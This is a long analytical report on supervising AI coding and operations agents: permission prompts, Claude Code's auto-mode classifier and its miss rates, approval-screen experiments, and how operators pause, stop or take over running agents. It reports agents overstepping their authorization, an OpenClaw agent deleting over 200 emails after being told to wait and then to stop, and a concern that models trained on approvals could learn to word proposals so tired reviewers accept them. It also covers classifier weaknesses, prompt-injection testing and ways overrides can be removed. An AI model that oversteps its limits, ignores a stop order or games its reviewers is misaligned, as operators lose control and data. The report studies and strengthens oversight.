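Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They could still be reviewing carefully, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they object when they can judge the work as a whole, though many of those rejections may concern a plan's quality rather than its safety.

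A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Without an automatic check, these users' commands would probably run unchecked.

Anthropic compared actual harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review and whose accounts had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe each harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

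These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flags harmless auto-mode sessions more readily, that alone would lower the second figure. People may also approve commands by hand because they work on riskier systems. The difference fits the experiment's result, but it could have other causes.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, sets out three routes for an action:

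1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and tasks for other agents.

Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

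The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad command. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, which could contain text that an attacker planted. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons at greater length about whatever the first flags and makes the final decision. More than twenty rules define what to block, such as irreversible deletion, weakening of security settings and changes to shared systems. The classifier then checks whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

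In the disk example, the administrator asked for free space and never mentioned B-17. The orchestrator picked the target itself and the deletion is irreversible, so the classifier should block it. The classifier could not confirm that a second copy existed, because it would not receive the storage service's listing. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

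After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the job or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If it is running without a user, it stops.

The classifier should never approve certain commands, even at the user's request, such as those that send code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organizations can add their own absolute prohibitions.

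Delegation needs a separate check. If an orchestrator tells a storage agent to delete B-17, the storage agent receives this as a user's instruction, so the deletion looks fully authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the person asked for. It also checks the second agent's actions when the results come back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

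### Why the error rates differ so much

Anthropic's March article reports error rates from three sets of actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested auto mode independently and found far higher error rates.

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorized actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | not measured | 0.4% |
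| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues: the 160 actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out actions nobody noticed.

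For a stress test of unclear authorization, Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered and how risky the environment was. A fixed rule determined which items each request authorized. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 went beyond that authorization, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

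The test was so much harder mainly because authorized and unauthorized items looked much alike. A request might cover the user's own job under one ticket number but not a colleague's job with nearly the same name. To judge such a command, the classifier has to determine who owns the job, often without enough information to do so.

The second reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits of a kind that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. But the classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions that did reach it.

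Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For B-17, it is easy to recognize that "delete" destroys data, but harder to judge whether the administrator's earlier remark about "clearing out the old backups" covered this set.

Ji and colleagues say their rates do not contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests measure different kinds of work. Neither test gives a general miss rate for auto mode. An operator who names exact targets should expect fewer failures than one who writes "free some disk space". The stress test used only one agent model and an early version of auto mode. A language model judged the actions, though a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. Ji and colleagues also did not give the 253 actions to people, who might also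 have struggled to tell the neighboring jobs apart.

In that test, auto mode only slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%. The classifier prevented some harmful changes, but also some that the tasks required.

The classifier has also been tested against deliberate attacks. In August, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% had succeeded on average with permission checks off, so this result is mostly evidence about the models rather than about how much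 the classifier adds.

### Rules that people write in advance

One possible remedy for fatigue is to let people decide once, by setting a rule before the work begins. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people who had no professional software background.

All participants supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and payments. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing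 information, deleting something and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when a prompt concerned overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

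People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Much of this comes from the rules participants chose. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they then approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private data, where "never" would have stopped every overreach action without blocking any required work, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

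We can't tell from Yan's experiment why these participants approved so many of the prompts they received. Part of the difference in approval rates may come from selection, since the people most opposed to an action could block it with "never" and so received no prompt about it. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

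The automatic-review group's results are relevant to systems that send doubtful commands to a person. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what the participant wanted. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and most people in the two groups without rules allowed it. Someone who agrees to a useful extra is exercising authority, even if an experimenter counts it as a failure. That is harder to say of permanently deleting an old timesheet, which about a third of those same participants approved. The day was also simulated, with no real money or data at stake, and having only four broad rules made exceptions difficult.

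### Screens that state the consequence

Giving administrators better information might help more than having them decide earlier. An administrator who sees the prompt "delete B-17" gets no warning that the orchestrator removed the second copy as a duplicate three steps earlier. Each deletion may look acceptable alone, but together they destroy the last good copy.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on this problem. The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asked to send a file built from the raw invoices.

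| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

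The last screen quoted the user's original restriction and described the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, with links to the log entries supporting that description. The volunteer made the judgment. For B-17, the description might read: "The orchestrator deleted the second copy at 14:10. This command would delete the remaining copy."

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, the consequence screen did no better than the log. Users of the two fullest screens took at least twice as long as users of the short description and found the work considerably more demanding.

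Stating a command's consequence clearly creates a new risk of automation bias. If the software wrongly states that a second copy of B-17 still exists, the administrator may trust that sentence more than she would have trusted a confusing log. Hossain and colleagues therefore want the software to link every statement to its evidence and show where evidence is missing. They did not test whether people notice a wrong summary.

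Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that produces these statements as an automatic gate. With two small language models as agents, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with the other. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. They propose that the gate should decide cases it can settle from the evidence, and that when evidence is missing, a person should be told what is missing and decide.

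Zhong and colleagues propose that people review the result instead of each command. Their experimental file system keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can work without interruption and correct its own mistakes, and the user makes one decision at the end, after seeing a list of the actual changes. The file system still asks before sensitive access, because reading a secret can't be undone. This would suit files on the administrator's own machine, but a remote storage service that deletes B-17 immediately would need its own similar holding area.

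Reviewers did much better in these experiments than in Anthropic's. In Yan's study, they stopped 60% of overreach when every action needed their approval. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, they stopped 45% of unsafe actions even with the plainest screen. The people and tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but bad actions were also far more common in these two studies. Seven of 18 actions were overreach in Yan's study and half were unsafe in Hossain's, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command per session. People may be more alert when so many requests are suspicious. An administrator's working day is much closer to Anthropic's setup, so the consequence screen may lose some of its advantage there.

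### Whether delegated review is still operator authority

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a mode in which Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". It is debatable whether those decisions still belong to the operator.

One argument that operators keep their authority in auto mode compares it to ordinary delegation. A manager who lets a deputy sign small invoices is still exercising her authority. An operator of auto mode can likewise define what counts as trusted, add prohibitions and return to manual approval whenever she likes. The 1,053-tester study strengthens this argument, since people who approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands exercise little control by answering prompts. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least, so feeling in control is evidently a poor measure of protection.

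The argument against this is that the operator never considers the particular command. Anthropic describes the classifier as a substitute for a human approver. The claim that the operator chose this arrangement is also weaker when it is the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, unless the user or an administrator sets something else. An operator who has never opened the settings has accepted the classifier only by not objecting to it.

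The operator is also least able to override the classifier when its mistakes do the most harm. When it wrongly blocks a command, the work stalls or changes course, and she can step in. But if it wrongly allows the deletion of B-17, the command runs without a prompt, and she may learn of it only from the result. Once the classifier allows a command, she can limit the damage only by reacting in time.

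So with an automatic reviewer, the operator still controls the policy but no longer authorizes each command herself. This is sensible for temporary files, but for consequential actions it conflicts with Supervisory Primacy, the principle that the operator must authorize each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is compatible with that principle. An operator could use the classifier for routine commands and require both its approval and her own for backup deletions. LogAct's policy allows this kind of combination, using different kinds of voter.

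The audit record should also distinguish the two kinds of authority. If the classifier approved the deletion of B-17, the entry should name both the classifier and the person who put its policy into effect. An entry that read only "approved by administrator" would suggest that she had judged a command she never saw.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. A user has to pursue her own task while judging the agent's steps, which come faster than she can follow. The more work the agent takes over, the less practice she gets and the less she knows about the state of the system when something goes wrong. After two years without choosing which backups to delete, for example, an administrator may no longer know which sets matter. The psychologist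 Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse, though they do not claim to have observed this. If developers treat user approvals as a sign of success, models may learn to write proposals that a tired person will accept, with confident summaries and few details.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both software and working conditions. A reviewer might record her own view before reading the agent's recommendation, or review related actions in one batch. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also recommend automatic checks for anything that needs no human judgment, so they agree with Anthropic that people should not have to approve every routine command. The two groups disagree more about how much effort should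 go into keeping people able to judge the rest.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and expects her to authorize its actions as it goes. Agents are also changing faster than people can adjust to them.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. No interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer who lacks the necessary expertise.
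- **Better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such models, and that training on human approval passes on the weaknesses of the people who approve.

The reply about adaptation has the weakest evidence. Much of the research cited for it concerns other kinds of automation or AI use, such as essay writing, and includes no experiment that follows people who supervise agents over months. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with fatigue within a session but is not evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

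That study also suggests a further objection, because keeping people fresh will not be enough if they catch only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. However, the testers had none of the support that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides some evidence that such support helps, since reviewers stopped 45% of unsafe actions with the plainest screen and 76% with the fullest one.

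A company could measure how well its own operators catch dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic planted commands in its testers' sessions. For example, the administrator might occasionally receive a request to delete a dummy backup set that her instructions tell her to keep. If she approved it, nothing would be lost, and the company could shorten her shift or improve the screen. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Administrators might then focus on recognizing the tests.

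## How an operator stops, reverses or takes over a running system

Since people and classifiers both let some bad commands through, an operator also needs ways to act after the gate has allowed a command. For the deletion of B-17, she has five:

| Form of override | What the administrator does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the deletion so that it can continue later | Someone resumes it without knowing why she paused it |
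| Stop | Ends the deletion for good | The files already deleted stay deleted |
| Revoke permission | Withdraws the orchestrator's right to delete backups | The storage service finishes a request it has already accepted |
| Reverse | Restores B-17 from a second copy | The second copy is missing or damaged |
| Take direct control | Locks the orchestrator out and works on the storage service herself | She doesn't know what state the orchestrator left it in |

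*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of a control layer for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. While an action is running, this layer can let it continue, pause it, stop it, roll it back or hand control to a person. In one example, a robot fetching an object pauses when someone comes too close and resumes once the area is clear.

Which of these an operator can use depends on the authority she has been given in advance. Qin and colleagues distinguish five modes:

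| Authority mode | When the person has a say | What this means for B-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-required | Before the action | She can refuse the deletion, but this mode alone gives her no way to halt it |
| Approval-on-escalation | Before high-risk actions only | She can refuse only if the system rates the deletion as high-risk |
| Interrupt-enabled | At any time during the action | She can pause or stop the deletion if she notices it soon enough |
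| Takeover-enabled | At any time, by assuming direct control | She can stop the deletion and rescue the remaining files herself |
| Review-only | After the action | She can find out why B-17 is gone |

For a backup deletion, the sensible choice is to require approval first and keep interruption and takeover available while the command runs. If approval were the only control, the administrator could do nothing about a fact she learned a minute after approving, while relying on interruption alone would mean she had to react before the damage was done.

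### Sending a stop order for B-17

Suppose B-17 contains 6,000 files. The executor sends the storage service requests to delete 100 files at a time, and the service deletes ten files a second, so the deletion takes ten minutes. After two minutes, with 1,200 files gone, the administrator learns that the second copy is corrupt. She can send a stop order to the model, the executor or the storage service.

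A message to the model is the slowest, because LogAct, the system built by Balakrishnan and colleagues, holds mail until the running command has returned its result. After the approval, the log would continue like this:

| Position | Type | Appended by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | Commit | Decider | Run 43 |
| 47 | Mail | Administrator | Stop, keep B-17 |
| 48 | Result | Executor | Storage service reports B-17 deleted |
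| 49 | Inference output | Driver | B-17 is already gone |

The log proves that she objected eight minutes before the deletion finished, but the model didn't receive her message until afterwards. None of LogAct's nine entry types is an instruction for an executor to abandon a command it has started. An abort entry only prevents a command from starting.

A halt signal bypasses the model and goes to the program that runs the executor. If the executor finishes its current batch and then stops, B-17 loses 1,300 files. The administrator can also withdraw the credential that lets the orchestrator delete backups. If the storage service rechecks credentials once a minute, the deletion stops within a minute of the withdrawal, and B-17 loses up to 1,800 files.

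These figures change if the executor sends only one request, "delete B-17", and the storage service carries out the deletion as a job of its own:

| Stop order | Files lost if the executor sends batches | Files lost if the service runs one job |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Halt signal to the executor | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| Withdrawn credential | Up to 1,800 | 6,000, unless the service rechecks during the job |

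In the last column, halting the executor ends only the program that was waiting for a reply, so the administrator would have to cancel the job at the storage service. Any connection that lets an orchestrator start long jobs should therefore also let the operator cancel them.

The three orders also depend on different parts of the system. The message works only if the model follows it. The halt signal doesn't depend on the model, but a faulty executor might fail to act on it. Withdrawing the credential depends on neither, because the storage service refuses the request. However, many services accept a signed credential until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If such a credential lasts an hour, withdrawing it after two minutes would not save any files.

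It therefore seems best to halt the executor and withdraw the credential at the same time, and then tell the model why. An orchestrator that receives only an "access denied" error may treat it as an obstacle and look for another way to free the space.

LogAct's administrators can also change the policy while the agent is running, for example to require their own vote on every deletion. In one run, Balakrishnan and colleagues changed the policy twice, after 312 and 655 seconds. The first change introduced a rule-based voter, which blocked attacks that had all succeeded until then. A policy change can stop the next command, but not one that the executor has already begun.

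Some products give users separate controls for messaging an agent and interrupting it. In Replit's *Message Queue*, a feature of its coding agent, a queued message waits until the agent's turn is over, "Steer now" moves it into the current turn, and a Stop control interrupts the work. This is clearer than a single text box, where a user who types "stop" can't tell which of the three will happen.

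### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not stop an AI agent from her phone while it was deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director*, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Screenshots she posted show her ordering it to stop by instant message (Krebs on Security, 2026), but she had to run to the computer to stop it.

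The evidence is Yue's own post and screenshots. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, gives the same account without independent confirmation. Still, there is little reason to doubt that the agent continued after Yue's messages, because she watched it happen in her own inbox and the story is embarrassing for someone in her job.

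The cause is less certain. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, and Yue believes the larger one triggered compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. Compaction may have removed her instruction to wait. An approval gate in the software would not have depended on the model's memory of that instruction.

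Compaction does not explain why her later messages failed, but OpenClaw's message handling might. According to *Steering queue*, part of OpenClaw's documentation from May, a new message does not interrupt a tool call that is already running. If the February version worked the same way, and the agent was deleting many emails in one call, her messages would have waited just as the administrator's message does in LogAct. OpenClaw also has an "interrupt" mode, which aborts the active run.

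Within days of the incident, a new version of OpenClaw expanded the list of phrases that the program treats as a stop order. The additions include "please stop", "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that", with or without exclamation marks. Because the program recognizes these phrases itself, they don't depend on the model's judgment. But the phrase has to be the whole message, so "please stop deleting and keep everything from March" presumably would not count as a stop order. This rule lets a user write "stop my newsletter subscriptions" without accidentally halting the agent, but a frightened user who adds a few words of explanation may fail to stop it. A stop button would avoid both problems, as long as it works from the phone.

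### How often people interrupt an agent

Yue happened to be watching when her agent went wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how closely users supervise Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

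More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the figures also fit a less reassuring explanation. Someone who no longer approves each action can correct a mistake only by interrupting, so her interruptions could increase even if she pays less attention. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions users failed to stop, or whether their interruptions came in time.

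Users seem to interrupt mostly to guide the work. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). Preventing damage was not among the five reasons listed, although it may account for some of the corrections.

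Long turns also limit how much a user can oversee by watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, and few people will watch a screen for that long. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, which helps users who aren't watching. But Claude can only ask when it recognizes that it is unsure, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

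Claude itself classified the reasons and the difficulty of the tasks, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. The results also come from one product that people use mainly for programming. They show that many people interrupt agents, but not how an administrator would behave during a ten-minute backup deletion.

### What a stop leaves behind

If the administrator halts the executor after it has deleted 1,300 files from B-17, 4,700 files remain. B-17 still appears in the list of backup sets and takes up most of its original space, but restoring from it may produce a broken system. A partly deleted backup can therefore be worse than a missing one. The first step after the stop should be to mark B-17 as damaged and prevent further changes to it.

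When an operator stops one command, others may still be waiting. LogAct normally has only one unfinished command at a time, so no approved deletions are queued behind the deletion of B-17. Other agents may send several calls together. According to its documentation, OpenClaw lets calls in a parallel batch run to the end even after a steering message arrives. If one of those calls deletes B-17 and another deletes B-18, a message about the first won't stop either deletion. A stop should therefore freeze the queue, and the administrator should see what is in it before she lets anything continue.

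An operator who stops an orchestrator can easily forget its sub-agents. If the orchestrator has handed part of the cleanup to a storage agent, that agent may keep working. OpenClaw's steering command affects only the current session's run, and its command for sub-agents just lets the user see them. In LogAct, each agent has its own log, so an order in one log does not automatically apply to the other agents.

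Sharma and Shah propose an untested architecture that could help. It gives delegated authority a limited scope, an expiry time and terms for revocation, and links it to the authority it came from. The storage agent could never receive more authority than the orchestrator had. If the administrator revoked the orchestrator's permission, the system could follow the links and revoke every permission derived from it. This would work only if the storage service checked those links before acting.

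Restarting can also undo a stop. After a LogAct executor restarts, the model proposes a recovery, which may be to finish the interrupted job. If the administrator killed the executor to save B-17, the model might propose deleting the remaining 4,700 files. Under the "on by default" policy, which needs no votes, the system would delete them. She should change the policy before she restarts the executor, and the record should distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash.

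An operator cannot undo some effects. Anthropic's study estimates that 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate relies on Claude judging each call separately. Deletions are hard to judge this way because they can be undone only if another copy exists.

### Reversing an action and reaching a safe state

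If a second copy of B-17 exists, the administrator can compensate for the deletion by restoring the missing files. This takes permission to write to the storage service, which she may just have withdrawn from the orchestrator. To avoid giving the orchestrator back the right to delete, she needs either a separate credential that can only restore files or enough access to do the work herself. The restoration could also make the damage worse, for example by copying corrupt files over the 4,700 good ones.

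It helps to decide on the remedy before the action begins. Qin and colleagues describe each of a robot's abilities, including its risk, the permissions it needs and whether it is reversible. For a backup deletion, the listed remedy might be "restore from the second copy, if its checksum is good". If there were no remedy, that would be a good reason to require approval or to move the files into a holding area for a week before deleting them.

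For physical actions, restoring the old state may be impossible, so the system has to find a safe state instead. Qin and colleagues point out that nobody can cancel a physical change symbolically. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, for example. If it is still holding the glass, it shouldn't simply cut power to its hand, but might need to keep its grip, stop moving and wait for a person.

A backup system could be considered safe when nothing can delete files, every damaged set has a warning label, and new backups can still run. The last condition matters because an administrator who stops everything to protect B-17 may also stop tonight's backups. If she leaves the system stopped over a weekend, the stop itself could cause data loss.

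### Halts that do not wait for a person

The administrator needed two minutes to learn about the corrupt copy. A program that checked the copy every second and halted the executor if a check failed would have been much faster. If the copy became corrupt just after the deletion began, the executor would stop at the end of its first batch, with 100 files deleted instead of 1,300.

Qin and colleagues tested automatic intervention in 1,000 randomized simulation trials. When conditions changed during an action, systems that checked only beforehand detected none of the resulting violations, while the full control layer detected 61.3%. Unsafe continuation fell from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of attempted recoveries succeeded while complying with the rules.

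The researchers set the detector's chance of noticing a violation in a single check to 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on which of the four environments it was in. These settings average 60%, so the measured 61.3% mainly confirms that the simulation worked as designed. It is not evidence that a detector on a real robot would do as well.

Repeated checks might improve the odds. If each check notices a violation with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of noticing it within *k* checks is

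1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

With *s* = 0.6, three independent checks would catch about 94% of violations, but real checks are often not independent. For example, a program that checks only whether the second copy exists, and not its checksum, will miss a corrupt copy every time.

Automatic halts also complicate the audit-first rule. In Flores Montano's design, a halt is a command like any other, so the system must write it to the log before sending it. If the log's disk is full, applying this rule strictly would block the halt too. Failing closed is safe when the command is "delete B-17", but blocking "stop deleting B-17" lets the deletion continue. It would be safer to send the halt anyway, record it elsewhere, and add it to the main log later.

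For industrial machines, Flores Montano leaves the emergency stop to separate, certified safety equipment, such as a light curtain that halts a robot when someone reaches into its path. His design governs higher-level decisions, such as whether the robot should start. This division is sensible because the emergency stop keeps working even if the orchestrator and its log both fail.

### Who can change the override

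An override protects B-17 only as long as nobody switches it off. The three main ways of building one differ in who can do that:

| Where the override is defined | Who can remove it | What removal involves |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime setting | Anyone who can edit the settings, sometimes the user in mid-session | A moment's work, possibly with no record |
| Policy entry in LogAct | Privileged administrators | One new entry, which stays in the log |
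| Signed build, as in Supervisory Primacy | Whoever can build, sign and install the software | A new version of the program |

A runtime setting is the most convenient control and the weakest. Outsiders may also be able to reach it. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. He warned that someone who gets into such a page can read the agent's credentials, impersonate its user and alter the agent's responses before the user sees them. An attacker could presumably show the user a message that the agent had stopped while it continued to work.

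LogAct's policy entries are better protected, and an auditor can see when the policy changed. However, a single administrator could set the policy to "on by default", let the orchestrator delete B-17 and then restore the old policy. The log would show this afterwards but not prevent it. A company could require two administrators to approve any change that removes a check.

Whether Flores Montano's rebuild requirement binds someone depends on what she controls:

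- **An administrator without the signing key** can't install an altered version, provided that the machine rejects unsigned software. The proposal works well against her.
- **The company that builds and signs the software** can remove the override, sign the result and install it as an ordinary update. For this company, a rebuild costs time and may leave a trace, but it isn't a real barrier.
- **Someone who controls the machine and the storage password** can leave the signed program untouched and delete B-17 with another one.
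- **Whoever decides which actions count as consequential** may not need to remove anything. If she reclassifies backup deletion as routine, the override remains in the software but no longer applies to B-17.

So the proposal restricts the system's users more than its makers. To restrict the makers too, a second organization would have to hold one of the keys needed for a valid signature and inspect each build before signing it. Flores Montano already asks for a similar separation in the audit log, where different people must run the service that writes the records and the service that stores them. He also lists periodic outside audits among his integrity constraints. The classification of actions would need the same protection as the code.

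If an override is fixed, the administrator can't turn off a faulty automatic halt that keeps stopping the nightly backup, and may have to wait days for a new build. She might then be tempted to run the backups with another program that has no override. A temporary exemption that two people must sign, and that expires automatically, would probably be safer than either a fixed override or no override.

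### When the operator does not answer

If the administrator is asleep when the orchestrator proposes deleting B-17, a system built on Supervisory Primacy waits and the backup stays. But doing nothing is not always the cautious choice, and the right default depends on what delay would do:

| Situation | Reasonable default after 15 minutes without an answer |
|---|---|
| Proposal to delete B-17 | Keep B-17 and ask a deputy |
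| Deletion of B-17 paused halfway | Keep it paused and protect the remaining files |
| B-17 is on a failing disk | Copy it to a spare disk, without deleting the original |
| The disk will be full within an hour | Pause low-priority jobs that write to it and call a deputy |

The third default lets the orchestrator act without an answer. This is acceptable because copying leaves the original in place and the administrator can delete the copy later. She should approve defaults like these in advance so the record can show whose decision the orchestrator followed.

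A deputy needs her own authority before the emergency starts. If she has to borrow the administrator's password, the log will record her actions under the administrator's name. Her authority might cover stopping and restoring but not deleting, and expire at the end of the shift. The system should also have a final default in case she doesn't answer either.

Some systems continue working only while an operator is present. Replit's agent processes queued messages automatically only while someone has the project open in an editor. An open editor doesn't prove that anyone is watching, so this is a weak test of presence for consequential actions.

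### When two operators disagree

Suppose one administrator approves deleting backup B-17 and a colleague objects. LogAct's policy can require both approvals (an AND rule), which lets either person prevent the deletion, or accept just one (an OR rule). AND is the better rule for deleting a backup. Stopping a deletion should use OR, so that either administrator can stop it, but resuming it should require both.

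LogAct's policies refer to types of voter, not to individual voters, and need only one vote of each type. If both administrators were the same type of voter, the AND rule would not guarantee that both had agreed. The designer would have to create separate types, such as "storage administrator" and "owner of the data".

Without an explicit rule, the software may settle a dispute between users by accident. In an example from OpenClaw's *queue steering* documentation, four users send messages while the agent is using a tool. By default, the model receives all four in order of arrival before its next decision. If one user wrote "delete B-17" and another "keep B-17", the model's output would in effect determine which instruction was followed. In "interrupt" mode, the program aborts the run and starts on the newest message, so the later instruction would take effect.

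Neither result reflects who has the authority to decide about B-17. A clearer rule would keep a stop in force until the person who ordered it, or a named superior, lifts it. The superior is necessary because one mistaken or stubborn person could otherwise hold up the work. The delay does little harm when a deletion can wait until morning, but for an urgent action such as moving data off a failing disk, the superior has to be someone who will answer the phone at night.

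## What recording and approval cost in time, attention and autonomy

Writing a command to the log takes perhaps ten milliseconds, while an administrator who answers the phone at night may still need ten minutes to decide about B-17. Most of the delay in an audit-first system therefore comes from people, and it depends mainly on how many commands the system *escalates*, or sends to a person because a rule or automatic check will not decide them alone.

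### The time for a run of commands

If an orchestrator issues its commands one after another, a run of *n* commands takes

*n* × (inference + record + automatic check + execution) + (number escalated) × (human wait).

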